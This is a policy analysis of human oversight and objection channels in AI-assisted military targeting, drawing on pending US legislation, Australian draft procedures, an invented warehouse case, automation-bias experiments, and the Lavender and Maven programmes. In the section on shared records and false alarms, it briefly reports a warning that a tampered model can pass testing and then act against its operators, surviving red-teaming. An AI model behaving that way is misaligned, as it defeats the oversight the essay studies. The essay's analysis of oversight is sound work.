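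Section 1647 of the Senate version would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force, including the ability to supervise, intervene in and end a system's use of it. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would train personnel to question, override or disengage AI outputs. Another section would have the Pentagon assess whether people who use AI are losing essential military skills. That matters for objections because an analyst who can no longer read an image unaided has little basis for disputing the software's analysis of it.

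Such training would make objections more likely, and the records would make them better informed, but neither would require anyone to reply. A soldier trained to question an output would still have to find an officer willing to listen, roughly as analysts do today.

The Senate text would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon could count a wrong nomination that an analyst caught in time as a near miss, and the repository would then show over months which kinds of target the software gets wrong. That might be more useful than many individual rulings, but it would not help resolve an objection to a target due to be struck that night. The repository's value would also depend on people reporting their near misses, and a unit under pressure has little reason to do so unless an objection generates the report automatically.

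Representative Sara Jacobs promoted two sections of the House version. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes it as covering problems from development to operation and requiring that they be tracked and fixed. Section 1524 would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. That would bring systems like Maven under the directive, which Clark called a "big change". The new policy would have to address human intervention and traceability, but Liang finds the House text less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. The department could satisfy the section without giving analysts any new power.

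Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such planning systems need congressional oversight. He also wants lawmakers to relax the controls promptly as the technology improves. A detailed hold written into statute would be hard to relax promptly, so it may be better for Congress to require a channel and a report on its results, and for the Pentagon to set the deadlines.

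None of these sections was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, eight days after a motion to begin debate failed in the Senate, where Democrats objected to the spending total and to the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that staff from the two chambers had begun reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's text in September. It predicted no floor action before December. The committee leaders were still working on a joint text when Congress returned from Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. They could drop or rewrite any of the AI provisions before a final vote.

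### Five draft procedures for Australian units

The article on The Cove addresses the work of a targeting cell more directly than the bills do. It proposes five procedures for units to try on exercise while Australian doctrine catches up. These are one contributor's drafts and are not binding, but they are specific enough to compare with a full objection channel.

The simplest proposal is a spoken exchange. The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about its data in one statement, and the commander acknowledges each by name before authorising a strike. The commander would at least know which model made the recommendation, but the exchange includes no question about whether anyone disagrees.

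The *bias flag* marks a target when the data behind the recommendation is suspect. It would apply if the data's origin was unknown, if an ally supplied the data, or if the model had recently been updated. The flag changes what the unit must document and whether a review follows, but it does not stop the strike. That makes it quick enough to use in a ninety-second decision. Its effect is limited, though, because it describes a class of data and gives no specific reason to think this target is wrong. In a coalition war, where allies supply much of the intelligence, so many targets might carry the flag that commanders would stop noticing it.

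The *second pair of eyes* has more force, because a second authority would have to agree to any AI-recommended strike that met a set threshold. The unit would decide the threshold, the rank and role of the second person, and the maximum delay. The threshold could be a level of expected civilian harm, or it could be met whenever an ally supplied the recommendation. A maximum delay makes sense for any hold on a moving target. But a threshold based on expected civilian harm can fail in the cases that matter most. If the software has mistaken a school for an empty barracks, the estimate of civilian harm will be low and there will be no second check. An analyst's objection could trigger the check whatever the estimate, but the Australian draft does not include that trigger or require the second authority to come from outside the approving chain.

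The legal officer's script consists of five questions, asked aloud and acknowledged by the commander. They ask:

- whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI;
- whether the expected civilian harm is still proportionate;
- where the data came from and which flags apply;
- whether Australian rules permit the strike, whatever standard the ally built into the tool;
- what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.

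The question about independent evidence is the most valuable of the five, because answering it requires a reason from outside the software to believe the target is real. But in the article's scenario the legal officer has thirty seconds, or six seconds for each question and answer. That is enough time to confirm that work was done, but not to discover that it wasn't. The same script could be a serious test for a deliberate target, when there is more time.

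The last procedure is a review after the strike. The unit would record the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any data flag. A higher formation would collect these records and incorporate the lessons into doctrine. The draft does not include dissent among the items to record. If units also recorded any objection and the response to it, reviewers could use the records to check how often objectors were right.

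The author also wants Australia to publish a table of standards that vary with the phase of targeting, the tempo and the role of the AI. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, the table would have 45 cells, all of which the article leaves for the military to fill. An objection channel would probably need to vary in the same way, because a rule strict enough for a bunker that analysts have watched for years would be too slow for a launcher that has just appeared.

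### A disputed nomination, hour by hour

In this entirely invented case, a command has adopted the terms set out above and is bombing a neighbouring state's missile forces.

At 06:10 the software nominates a walled warehouse on the edge of a town as a depot for missile parts, with a confidence of 0.91. The evidence in the folder is an informant's report from fourteen months earlier and drone footage of lorries at the gate the previous night. The command requires intelligence on such targets to be less than ninety days old. The footage meets that requirement but does not show what the lorries were carrying.

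An analyst opens the folder at 06:25. She notices refrigeration units on several of the lorries, then finds a commercial satellite image from the week before that shows people queuing along the north wall. She suspects that the warehouse distributes food. At 06:32 she files an objection, citing the age of the informant's report and the possible presence of civilians. She adds that an hour of daytime footage would probably settle the question. The software places a hard hold on the warehouse and alerts the duty intelligence officer, who has until 10:32 to answer.

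He replies at 09:50 that the lorries match a type used by the missile brigade and that the people in the queue may have been workers. The analyst knows that civilian hauliers use the same lorries, so she escalates at 10:05. The dispute goes to a major at another headquarters, who has until 18:05 to rule. At 11:40 the major asks for a drone, but none is free until 14:20. The targeting board meets at 14:00 and approves the next day's list without the warehouse, and the planners reassign the warehouse's aircraft to a bridge.

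The footage supports both sides. Families are queuing at the north door, while two long trailers stand under tarpaulins in a yard to the south. At 15:02 one of the trailers drives away, and two minutes later the software nominates it as a dynamic target. The hold on the warehouse does not cover it. Another analyst objects at 15:06 because nobody can see the load, which starts a soft hold. The duty officer is busy with another target and misses the ten-minute deadline, so at 15:16 the objection goes to the colonel who authorises dynamic strikes. The colonel reads it, checks that the road is clear and overrides it at 15:18, writing that the trailer's length matches the brigade's launchers. An aircraft hits the trailer at 15:23. If there had been a tunnel fifteen minutes' drive from the yard, the twelve-minute hold would have let the trailer reach it.

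The major rules on the warehouse at 16:45, ten hours and thirteen minutes after the first objection. The evidence supports military use of the yard but not of the main hall, so the hold on the site as described stays in place. The commander could ask his superior to override the ruling, but he has his staff nominate the yard separately, with a new estimate of civilian harm and a condition that aircraft strike only after dark, when the queue has gone. The yard goes on the list a day later than the warehouse would have.

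Ground troops find launcher rails in the wreckage of the trailer, so the analyst who objected to that strike was wrong. Four months later his superior gives him the lowest evaluation of his career. Because the evaluation comes within a year of a logged objection, it goes to an investigator outside the command before it can enter his file, and the superior has to explain it.

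## The case that people cannot object fast enough

The hypothetical dispute over the warehouse took more than ten hours and occupied an analyst, a duty officer and a major. Some critics of current targeting practice doubt that people can give hundreds of targets a day anything like that much attention. Some of these critics would have software raise the objections, because it can read every folder, while others would slow targeting down until people can read the folders themselves.

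### A red team made of software

Dan Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight and also gain the speed that AI offers. He calculates that at a thousand strikes a day, each decision gets about 86 seconds. He concludes that militaries should redesign oversight so that AI does part of it, including challenging targets.

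Summers's most ambitious suggestion is a live red team. A red team is normally a group of people who challenge their own side's plan to find its weaknesses. Summers would have AI do this continuously, testing targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. He also suggests more modest uses of AI, such as finding relevant precedents or warning that a strike would trouble an ally.

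This goes further than the human channel described earlier, in which an analyst could dispute only the facts about a target. Summers writes that in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. His example is an enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. The commander has caused scores of coalition deaths, but he is in talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel. The strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks.

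Summers says no algorithm can resolve that choice. Software could at most remind the decision-maker of the talks, and only if someone had given it access to that closely held secret.

### How an automated challenge could work

The following steps are an illustration, not Summers's design. They again use the example of the warehouse that the targeting software nominated as a depot for missile parts.

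1. The targeting software sends a second model a fixed copy of the folder. It leaves out its own confidence score of 0.91, which might pull the second model towards the same answer.
2. The second model splits the nomination into claims that evidence could contradict: that the building holds missile parts, that the lorries belong to the missile brigade, and that no civilians use the site.
3. Ordinary code checks the dates, the coordinates and the no-strike list. It finds that the informant's report is fourteen months old, far beyond the command's limit of ninety days.
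4. The second model searches sources that the first did not use, such as commercial satellite images and public websites. It finds the picture of people queuing along the north wall.
5. It drafts the most plausible innocent explanation, that the warehouse distributes food, and lists the evidence that would settle the question.
6. The system logs the challenge with a link to every source. A serious challenge starts a hold and goes to the duty intelligence officer.
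7. The officer answers it. Staff later record whether the challenge was right, and engineers use those records to adjust how readily the system raises one.

The log matters because militaries learn from their mistakes by reconstructing them. Summers's War on the Rocks article cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which established what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators would need the same information about the second model.

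The first five steps might take minutes. The sixth returns the dispute to a person, who is as busy as before.

### Shared records and false alarms

The school at Minab is a good test of the idea. It was once inside the perimeter of the neighbouring naval base. Military Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall appearing between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. A check that compared old and new images, or searched the web, would have had a good chance of flagging the school.

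A check against only the military's own target database could easily have missed the error, because the error was an outdated entry in that database. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that people had raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier and that the record stayed the same. A second model would therefore add little unless it used a different source of data.

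Models can also share blind spots because they were trained on similar examples. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, developers first trained Maven's image recognition on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until they added pictures from there. A second model with the same training would probably have failed in the same places. Sabotage could have a similar effect. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a tampered model can behave normally in testing and then act against its operators in the field. Research suggests that such behaviour can survive red-teaming.

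The burden of false alarms is easier to estimate, at least with invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of 340 nominations a day, or 17, are wrong, and that the check catches 80% of those but also mistakenly challenges 10% of the sound nominations. It would then raise about 46 challenges a day, of which about 14 would be right. Spending ten minutes on each challenge would take less than eight hours of work, compared with about 57 hours for spending ten minutes on every nomination.

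But about seven in ten challenges would be false, and officers who noticed this might begin to dismiss them all. The check would also work less well if the models shared a source of error. If ten of the 17 wrong nominations came from a database that both models relied on, the check might catch only six of the other seven. The remaining 11 wrong targets would then go forward marked as having passed the check.

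An armed force could measure this before relying on the system. It could plant known errors in old folders, put half of them in the shared database, and count how many the check finds in each half.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) illustrates a further danger with a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures. The aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when software highlights one building, and the commander's choice narrows to that building. Summers accepts that software can quietly determine which options a commander sees. An automated red team could also determine which doubts an officer sees. If it ranked 46 challenges and the officer had time for ten, the ranking would largely determine which targets received a second look.

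Summers also concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that people tend to defer to sophisticated systems. He treats these as problems for designers to solve, and expects that governments will need to trust the technology more than they are now comfortable doing. That is a lot of trust to ask for when no one has published how often the second model misses what the first one missed.

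### Slowing the targeting down

The opposing camp first argues that the volume of targets weakens existing checks. Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, writes that AI can produce target lists so long that staff under time pressure skip verification or validation entirely. She also warns of anchoring, in which a first estimate influences every later one. If the software predicts few civilian deaths, a commander may stay close to that number even when new information points to many more.

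She and Taylor Kate Woodcock, another specialist in international law, later argued that delay is useful in itself. They wrote that "friction is not inefficiency", because it gives people room to verify, doubt and assess the law. Without it, they argued, people increasingly approve the software's output instead of examining the intelligence behind it.

To show the scale of the problem, the two lawyers cite reports that about 5,000 targets were attacked in 96 hours and that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 an hour. They also state that Grok generated 2,000 of the 5,000, which goes beyond the evidence. In *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, Daitzman found nothing in the public record establishing that Grok selected targets. The 2,000 figure comes from a declaration by Stanley, who did not claim in it that Grok selected them.

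Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws the most restrictive conclusion, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States could lift it only after meeting several conditions, including keeping the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle.

The law of war requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast method, and so leaves itself no time to check, cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is more persuasive for deliberate targets than for dynamic ones, where the enemy sets much of the pace.

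The argument from Human Rights Watch and from Woodcock and Dorsey also applies to formal objection channels, though neither source discusses them. If analysts have no time to examine targets, they will file few objections. After a mistaken strike, the command could then cite the channel and its empty log as proof that its analysts had agreed, making inadequate review look adequate.

Human Rights Watch gives no number for a safe pace. One way to set a limit would be to tie the number of approvals to the staff available, so that a commander who wanted more approvals would have to find more reviewers. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day, at thirty minutes a nomination, could review 320 nominations a day, slightly fewer than the American daily average in Iran. The weakness is that a busy command could record thirty minutes for reviews that took less time.

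### The September 2026 hearing

Several witnesses raised similar worries in Congress in September 2026. The hearing was about the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to its official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a faster process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

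In Military Times's account, though, the witnesses mostly wanted better testing, training and records, and none asked for a cap on the pace or number of strikes. Mysyshyn wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to show whether operators can interrupt a system. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

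Both camps need the data Feldstein asks about. Without them, nobody outside the military can show that slower strikes hit fewer wrong targets, or that an automated check would have caught the errors. The data are unlikely to become available. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm. When reporters asked about AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026).

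The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story supports human judgement, but it is weaker support for giving people more time, because Ellison had very little time and could clearly see a man's face, which an analyst with a target folder cannot.

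### The five-second window

The most precise time limit currently proposed comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified, and the law would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

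The number comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The group writes that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range.

The group's own military example suggests that five seconds may be too short. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, and its operator had less than ten seconds to act. The paper says that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which makes the distinction between manual and automatic operation meaningless. It presents the window as necessary but not sufficient for oversight, since operators also need training and a display that explains the recommendation.

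The proposal concerns autonomous weapons and does not cover nominations. Even if Congress extended it to them, it would change very little, because Israeli officers reportedly spent around 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, on each person nominated by a system called Lavender in Gaza. A useful minimum for nominations would have to be at least a few minutes, to allow time to open the folder, find another source and write a sentence or two.

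### Replies

Supporters of automated challenge can answer the case for limits by pointing to what rivals may do. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece mainly about cyber operations, argues that adversaries may remove human review and act far faster than a force that keeps it. But it treats lethal strikes as a harder case that "we are not ready to answer".

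A better reply is that more time does not supply missing information. An analyst relying on an outdated database would still have seen a military compound at Minab after an afternoon's work, but software that searched other sources might have found the school in a minute. Automation could also give analysts the time that critics want them to have. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions such as legal compliance, though it adds that this would happen "in a perfect world".

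Those who want limits on tempo can reply that a person must still answer every serious challenge. A staff may keep up with 46 challenges a day, but with several hundred, officers would either dismiss most of them or strike more slowly, which would itself be an unplanned limit on tempo. The second model could also do harm when it finds no problem with a target, because a tired officer would have one more reason to approve it.

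Advocates of automated checks and advocates of a slower pace both doubt that a channel run by people would catch enough errors. The first group would say that analysts review only some nominations and may not object for fear of harming their careers, while software can test every nomination at any hour. The second group would say that a right to object is little use to analysts who have no time to find grounds for an objection.

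Supporters of a human channel have a reasonable answer to each. The analyst in the warehouse case knew that civilian hauliers used the same lorries as the missile brigade, and a fact like that may not be in any database. Speed is not always the obstacle, either. In a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said his colleagues routinely warned senior staff about facility records that had not been reviewed for years. He said that they had ample time to object, but that their superiors considered the state of the records acceptable.

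## Would analysts see enough to object?

Analysts have to notice a problem before they can object to it. The former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst's colleagues had at least noticed that their facility records were old. Whether analysts notice errors depends on how they treat the software's output, how often that output is wrong and what the target folder lets them see.

### How automation bias works

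Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. People use the machine's answer as a mental shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a school as a target because the software labelled it a barracks. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, as when an analyst overlooks a clinic that the software didn't flag.

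Better software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked two hundred suggestions and found them all good has little reason to check the next one. Katrina Manson described one similar case to GZERO Media. An Army artillery targeter was sceptical of the software at first, as one would want an analyst to be, but he came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had picked each target.

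People can also reject good advice from an algorithm, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Analysts with this tendency would use an objection channel to delay sound targets.

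### Experiments on the public and on cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice pictures, they identified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

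Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the software. The differences are modest, though, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The participants also did little better than chance on their own, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had little accuracy to lose by following the AI's advice.

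In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 9.0% for the young civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Among people who received wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

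This is encouraging evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply obey the software. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the gap but did not test that. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) also recommends training people to assess software's output critically.

Resisting bad advice was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in a headquarters. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst opens a folder that already contains the AI's claim. The cadets were also volunteers taking a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit, while an analyst may be ten hours into a shift. The experiment did not count cadets as misled if they first chose the wrong answer and then saw the AI agree, but in a targeting cell that agreement would mean no objection. It also could not detect errors of omission.

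The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more reliable, because the researchers had randomised right and wrong advice under both descriptions. A command that tells its analysts the software has passed thorough tests may therefore receive fewer objections, even if the tests were poor.

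The cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the civilians, but this is weak evidence of how often analysts would use an objection channel to dispute sound targets. The 236 cadets faced 1,180 easy trials, and about 44% of trials came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easy trials with advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, almost all of that number, so the 44.4% seems to count cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer.

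Kahn and colleagues call their result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The adviser in their experiment only called an aircraft friendly or hostile, while a language model can also write a persuasive paragraph explaining why. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey point out that companies mostly test such models in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about how people use them under pressure and within a hierarchy. They add that many of these models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

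### Lavender

The best-known account of reviewers who could not see enough to object comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described software that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the army then bombed many of them in their homes.

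About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that it had correctly linked the person to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved wider use of the software. From that point, the sources said, nobody required officers to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen a person. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

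That check could catch a mistake only when the target was female. The officers said Lavender also picked out police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Most of those people were male. Listening to one of these men for 20 seconds would have given an officer no grounds to object, and a few more minutes with the same recording might not have helped.

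The error rate of roughly 10% is also uncertain, because it comes from one sample checked at an early stage. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, who were presumably less likely to be militants. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a militant, the true error rate was higher from the start.

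The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one.

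That last denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture an Israeli colonel gave in 2023. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. The claim about independent checks is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, because a written directive can require a check that officers under pressure skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

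Outside researchers disagree about the rest. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders have accepted one error in ten as policy, an officer using an objection channel would still need evidence about the particular person targeted, because a general worry about the software would not be enough.

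### Maven's accuracy

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. In its first combat trials, at the end of 2017, the algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. The tests measured different things in different places, so the lower figure does not show that the software got worse.

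They also don't show what share of Maven's nominations were wrong. A system can score 60% because it misses real tanks or because it labels other objects as tanks. An analyst can object to a false tank when the system nominates one, but no channel lets her contest its failure to nominate a real one.

Newer evidence concerns harm and speed more than accuracy. Shabibi worked with Airwars to examine American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved targeting there (*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, 2026). According to figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, then 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Most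 of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

Maven may have had little to do with either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement of near certainty before a strike. Shabibi says that other factors contributed, and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. His findings undercut the claim that the software has a record of protecting civilians, but they are not enough to calculate an error rate.

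The Pentagon's civilian protection centre built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this Pentagon figure and that faster checks are not necessarily better. Such a layer could still help an analyst, because it might put a school or a food queue on the same screen as the target nomination. The centre shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

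### What an analyst needs in order to object

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how drivers in Amsterdam can contest parking fines. The city sends out cars with cameras that read number plates, and software checks whether each car's parking is paid for. Before the city issues a fine, a person looks at four photographs to see whether the driver was, for example, unloading at the kerb. The driver then has six weeks to appeal and can view the photographs on a website. The rules are also public, so the driver can compare the photographs with the rules and argue that the fine is wrong.

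To object, analysts would need to know the rule a target must meet as much as they need information about the target. Alfrink and colleagues cite Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explanations, which describe how a system reached its output, and justifications, which measure that output against a standard outside the system. Contesting a decision takes both, because the objector has to show that the result was wrong or inadequate, and a description of how the software works is not enough to show that.

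In the invented warehouse case, an explanation might be that the software gave most weight to lorries at the gate and an informant's report. An analyst could accept this and still not know whether the warehouse was a lawful target. She would also need to know what evidence the command requires before it calls a building a missile depot, and how old that evidence may be. Her objection to the informant's report was based on that age limit.

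*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) shows how an accurate explanation can still give someone too little to argue with. In its example, software refuses a loan because the applicant has taken career breaks. Many common explanation tools would report only that the breaks counted against her. If she could see the rule, she would learn that the software treats any break as a lack of continuous employment, and could object that this penalises parental leave. Similarly, "lorries at gate: high importance" gives an analyst little basis for an objection. If the explanation stated that the software treats this model of lorry as belonging to the missile brigade, an analyst who knows who else drives it could dispute that.

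A usable folder would therefore link each claim about the target to its source and show whether two reports that appear to agree came from the same informant. Some analysts will lack the clearance to learn who the informant is, but the folder can still give them the report's date and a grade for the informant's reliability. Images need the date they were taken, which can be much earlier than the date they were loaded into the system. Records also need their original dates, as the stale data behind the Minab strike suggests.

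Analysts need a plain definition of the confidence score. A score of 0.91 might mean that 91 of every 100 similar nominations proved right in testing, or only that the image closely resembles the training examples. Even in the first case, the score applies only to conditions like those of the test, so a score measured over desert may be unreliable over snow. Analysts also need to know what the software was designed to detect. A reviewer who knew that Lavender's training data counted ministry employees as operatives would have interpreted its ratings differently.

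Contrary evidence is the item most likely to be missing, because software that builds a case for a target is unlikely to include evidence against it, such as a picture of people queuing for food, unless someone designs it to. A required field for the most plausible innocent explanation would help, whether filled in by a person or an automated challenger.

Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best make people verify the output for themselves. One easy way to do this would be to follow the order of the aircraft experiment and have the analyst record what she thinks the image shows before she sees the software's label and score. At a minute each, that would add nearly six hours of work for 340 targets. A staff could probably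 spare that time for buildings but not for every moving vehicle.

### How many objections would be right?

Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations in a day and 100 of them are wrong. Analysts object to half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, to 5% of the 900 good ones. That gives 50 sound objections and 45 mistaken ones, so about 53% of the objections are sound. An officer answering them would have good reason to read each one carefully.

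Now suppose that engineers improve the software until only 10 nominations are wrong, and the analysts behave exactly as before. They make 5 sound objections and about 50 mistaken ones. Only 9% are sound, although the analysts are no less skilled than they were. The general rule is:

sound share = (wrong nominations × share caught) ÷ (wrong nominations × share caught + good nominations × share disputed by mistake)

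As wrong nominations become rare, good ones outnumber them so heavily that even a small rate of mistaken objections to good nominations means most objections are mistaken. The table shows the result under different assumptions, with all numbers invented because no military has published either rate.

| Wrong nominations in 1,000 | Share of wrong ones caught | Share of good ones disputed | Objections | Sound objections | Wrong targets nobody disputes |
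|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 95 | 53% | 50 |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | about 55 | 9% | 5 |
| 10 | 20% | 5% | about 52 | 4% | 8 |
| 10 | 50% | 1% | about 15 | 34% | 5 |

Automation bias makes the third row plausible, because the more accurate software is, the less people check it. The last row is more hopeful and shows where better folders would help most. An analyst who can see that a report is recent and independently confirmed can drop a doubt she might otherwise have logged.

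However, it would be a mistake to ask analysts to object whenever they read an image differently from the software. Suppose they are right 84% of the time, like the analysts in the Maven tests, and their errors are independent of the software's. If 10 nominations were wrong, they would catch about 8 but also dispute 158 good ones, so only 5% of their objections would be sound. Requiring a specific ground, such as an expired report or visible civilians, can filter out mere disagreement.

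The channel can still be useful when most objections are mistaken. In the second row, officers would deal with about 50 mistaken objections to stop 5 wrong strikes, which many commanders might accept when the target is a building that can still be struck the next day. The danger is that officers will dismiss the 5 sound objections too, as can happen when an automated check raises many false alarms.

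The calculation also slightly undercounts sound objections, because it counts an objection as sound only if the target was wrong. Under the terms set out earlier, an analyst may also object that a nomination is unproven. If she objects because the folder relies on an expired report, she is right to do so even if the building later turns out to be the depot described in it. A command that tracked whether objections were sound would need to record separately whether the evidence was adequate and whether the target was correctly identified.

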